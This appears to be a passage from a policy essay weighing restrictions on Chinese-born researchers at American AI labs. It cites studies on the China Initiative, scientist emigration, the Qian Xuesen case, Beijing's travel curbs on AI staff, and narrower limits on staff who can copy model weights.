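The United States has tried focusing investigations on links with one country. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative against Chinese economic espionage. In practice it mostly pursued academics who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications. By early 2022, when the department stopped using the name, the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged around two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. His research group dispersed after his arrest in January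 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

In his editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the campaign had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. This doesn't rule out theft, since disclosure forms are a bad place to look for it, but it does suggest that investigators who start from a link to China will find many such links.

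*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023) is the best-known study of the harm from exclusion. It used a database of more than 200 million papers to find scientists with Chinese surnames who began publishing in the United States and later gave an address abroad. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. The centre also reports that departures rose 75 percent after the initiative began. The share of leavers who went to China rose from 48 to 67 percent, so the number moving there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760 a year.

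The initiative can't account for most of that growth. In the preprint, Xie and colleagues show that by 2018 returns to China among junior scholars were already four to five times their 2005–2010 level, and that by 2021 they had reached five to six times that level in most fields. China was spending heavily on science throughout, and the pandemic began halfway through the later period. Comparing departures before and after 2018 can't separate the effects of the spending and the pandemic from the initiative's.

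The study also includes a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72 percent |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61 percent |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had received them) | 45 percent |
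| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89 percent |

The respondents were a convenience sample recruited for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's case, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to respond. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the initiative's effect. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving, and they point out that very few Chinese scientists have returned to China, relative to the number in the United States.

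Of those asked why they felt unsafe, 37 percent said they feared that the American or Chinese government might retaliate against their family, friends or collaborators. This answer is directly relevant to coercion, but it combined the two governments, so it doesn't show how many people feared Beijing. American investigations were cited by 67 percent.

Investigations can also harm research even when nobody leaves. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines inquiries by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before the inquiries published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their papers had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed had lost their NIH funding for several years.

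All of this evidence comes from universities. An engineer at OpenAI doesn't apply for federal grants and earns far more than a professor, so a similar campaign at the labs might drive out fewer people or different ones.

### Who stays and who goes

The most useful figures for AI come from Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, who followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). The ten who returned included two founders of start-ups and two senior figures at technology companies.

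These were established researchers, and younger people may choose differently. Over nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the rate is about 83 percent, according to SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a survey in which about half of Chinese science and technology students planned to stay and half planned to return. Students' plans often change once they have a job offer, so the 83 percent rate is the better guide.

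American policy is only part of the reason people leave. In *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*, Wu reports that Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, turned down several ways to stay after his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon because he wanted to start a company. Some Chinese founders told Wu that building a start-up was easier at home, where they had larger networks and a deep pool of engineers.

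Nobody seems to have published figures on how many researchers left American labs, or declined to join them, because of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Visa applications by Anthropic and OpenAI jumped in the first three months of 2026, before the order. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that the Trump administration has made hiring foreign researchers harder, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants. China still attracts few foreign researchers. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved from the United States to China.

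The older tallies don't fill the gap. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 scientists who left US jobs for full-time jobs in China between the start of 2024 and sometime in 2025, but only a handful worked on AI.

A ban could itself move know-how to China legally. In the invented example, a ban meant to stop seven spies excluded 1,993 honest people. If one in ten of those honest people then took a job in China, about 200 engineers with experience of frontier training would go there. These numbers alone don't settle whether a ban does more harm than good, because a spy with the weights may do more damage than dozens of engineers with ordinary experience. A ban only on new hires would avoid this problem, since people who never joined a lab can't take its methods home, but the lab would lose their work.

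How much returning scientists help China is uncertain. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, argue that their departure may hurt the United States less than people assume. But Ru, Tang and colleagues, in a 2026 working paper summarised by SCCEI, found evidence that returnees do help China, using elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. Chinese scientists who wrote a paper with a returnee produced work about 8 percent better that year, measured by citations, and about 15 percent better three years later. One would expect this growth if returnees were passing on skills that take time to learn. However, the paper doesn't cover AI, and the effects were much weaker in the life sciences.

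China also depends less on returnees than it once did. Wu cites a study by Stanford's Hoover Institution in which 53.5 percent of 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's main models had never studied or worked abroad. Of those with American experience, 70 percent had gone back to China. The study included only people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so the 70 percent figure isn't a return rate for Chinese researchers in general.

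### Qian Xuesen

The usual warning against exclusion is the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who came to the United States from China in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on secret military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it believed he had been a Communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date.

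The United States let him go in 1955, during negotiations with China over each side's detained citizens. He went on to lead the Chinese missile programme. No court ever found that he had spied. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, later called his expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Qian's skills were evidently still useful after five years of waiting. He could organise a research programme and train engineers, and neither ability depended on the latest American results. But he is an extreme example, because China had few people like him in 1955. The Soviet Union also supplied missiles, drawings and advisers. Losing one Chinese engineer from a frontier lab today would matter far less, because DeepSeek and its competitors already have hundreds of capable researchers.

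### China's limits on its own researchers

Beijing also fears losing know-how. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it began extending the restrictions to some of their families, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times and based on unnamed sources. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval to go abroad, even for a short trip. It is unclear how many families this covers.

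China had long applied similar restrictions to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, and has now extended them to private-sector AI engineers. Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September and cover possible violations of industrial and technological security as well as criminal investigations. Officials grew more worried after Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. China eventually made Meta unwind the deal, and CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* says that two of Manus's founders were reportedly barred from leaving the country during the review.

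The restrictions suggest that Beijing considers what these people know valuable even when they carry no files. If it were worried only about stolen code, it would search laptops at the airport. The family rule seems intended to keep short trips from turning into permanent moves. An executive's children have no training methods to reveal, but an executive whose family is already abroad has less reason to come home.

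This also gives some support to the coercion argument, since it shows the Chinese government using family ties to control what AI staff do. The evidence is indirect, because keeping a family in China to make an executive return is different from threatening an engineer's parents to make her steal, and the known restrictions apply to people who work in China.

The restrictions also have a downside for China. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for the restrictions to apply to them. The United States could benefit only if its labs were still allowed to hire these engineers.

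### Narrower restrictions

A restriction can apply to a few jobs instead of a whole workforce. In the invented example, suppose 50 jobs at the labs came with permission to copy weights, and the rival's citizens held ten of them. Barring the rival's citizens from those jobs would mean moving ten people to other work, while excluding them from the labs altogether would affect 2,000. Even the smaller restriction would need legal backing, because American employment law limits discrimination by national origin.

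Judging people by their individual ties fits the coercion argument best, but it is hard to decide which ties should count. The Energy Department asks researchers from countries of risk about close relatives who work for those countries' governments. A lab could ask all its staff the same question, including those born in the United States. But employees would not have to report a relative such as a retired schoolteacher in Wuhan, whom officials could visit just as easily. If the lab instead asked about any relative in China, nearly every Chinese-born employee would have to say yes, and the rule would amount to a restriction by birthplace.

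Any question the lab asks depends on honest answers. An engineer whose parents have been visited by the security services is the lab's best source, but she won't report the visit if she expects to lose her job. A lab that promises to keep such people employed, perhaps in a less sensitive role, may learn about pressure before anything is stolen. If it banned all Chinese nationals, it could no longer learn this from the people it removed, and their naturalised colleagues would learn to keep quiet.

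The remaining option is to restrict citizens of a few countries, as the GATE Act would at the national laboratories. This would spare the Canadian developers and British researchers whom the June order cut off. The harm to the labs would depend mostly on whether the list included China. Chinese researchers made up 38 percent of the top tier at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2023 count, so a list that included China would exclude most of the people in that tier whom a worldwide ban would exclude. A list of only Russia, Iran and North Korea would do the labs little harm, but it would leave out China, the country that worries Washington most.

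For that reason, a short list makes more sense for the few posts with access to weights than for hiring in general. A Chinese researcher could then work on training methods at the lab without being able to copy the finished model, though she would still learn the methods and could one day take them home.
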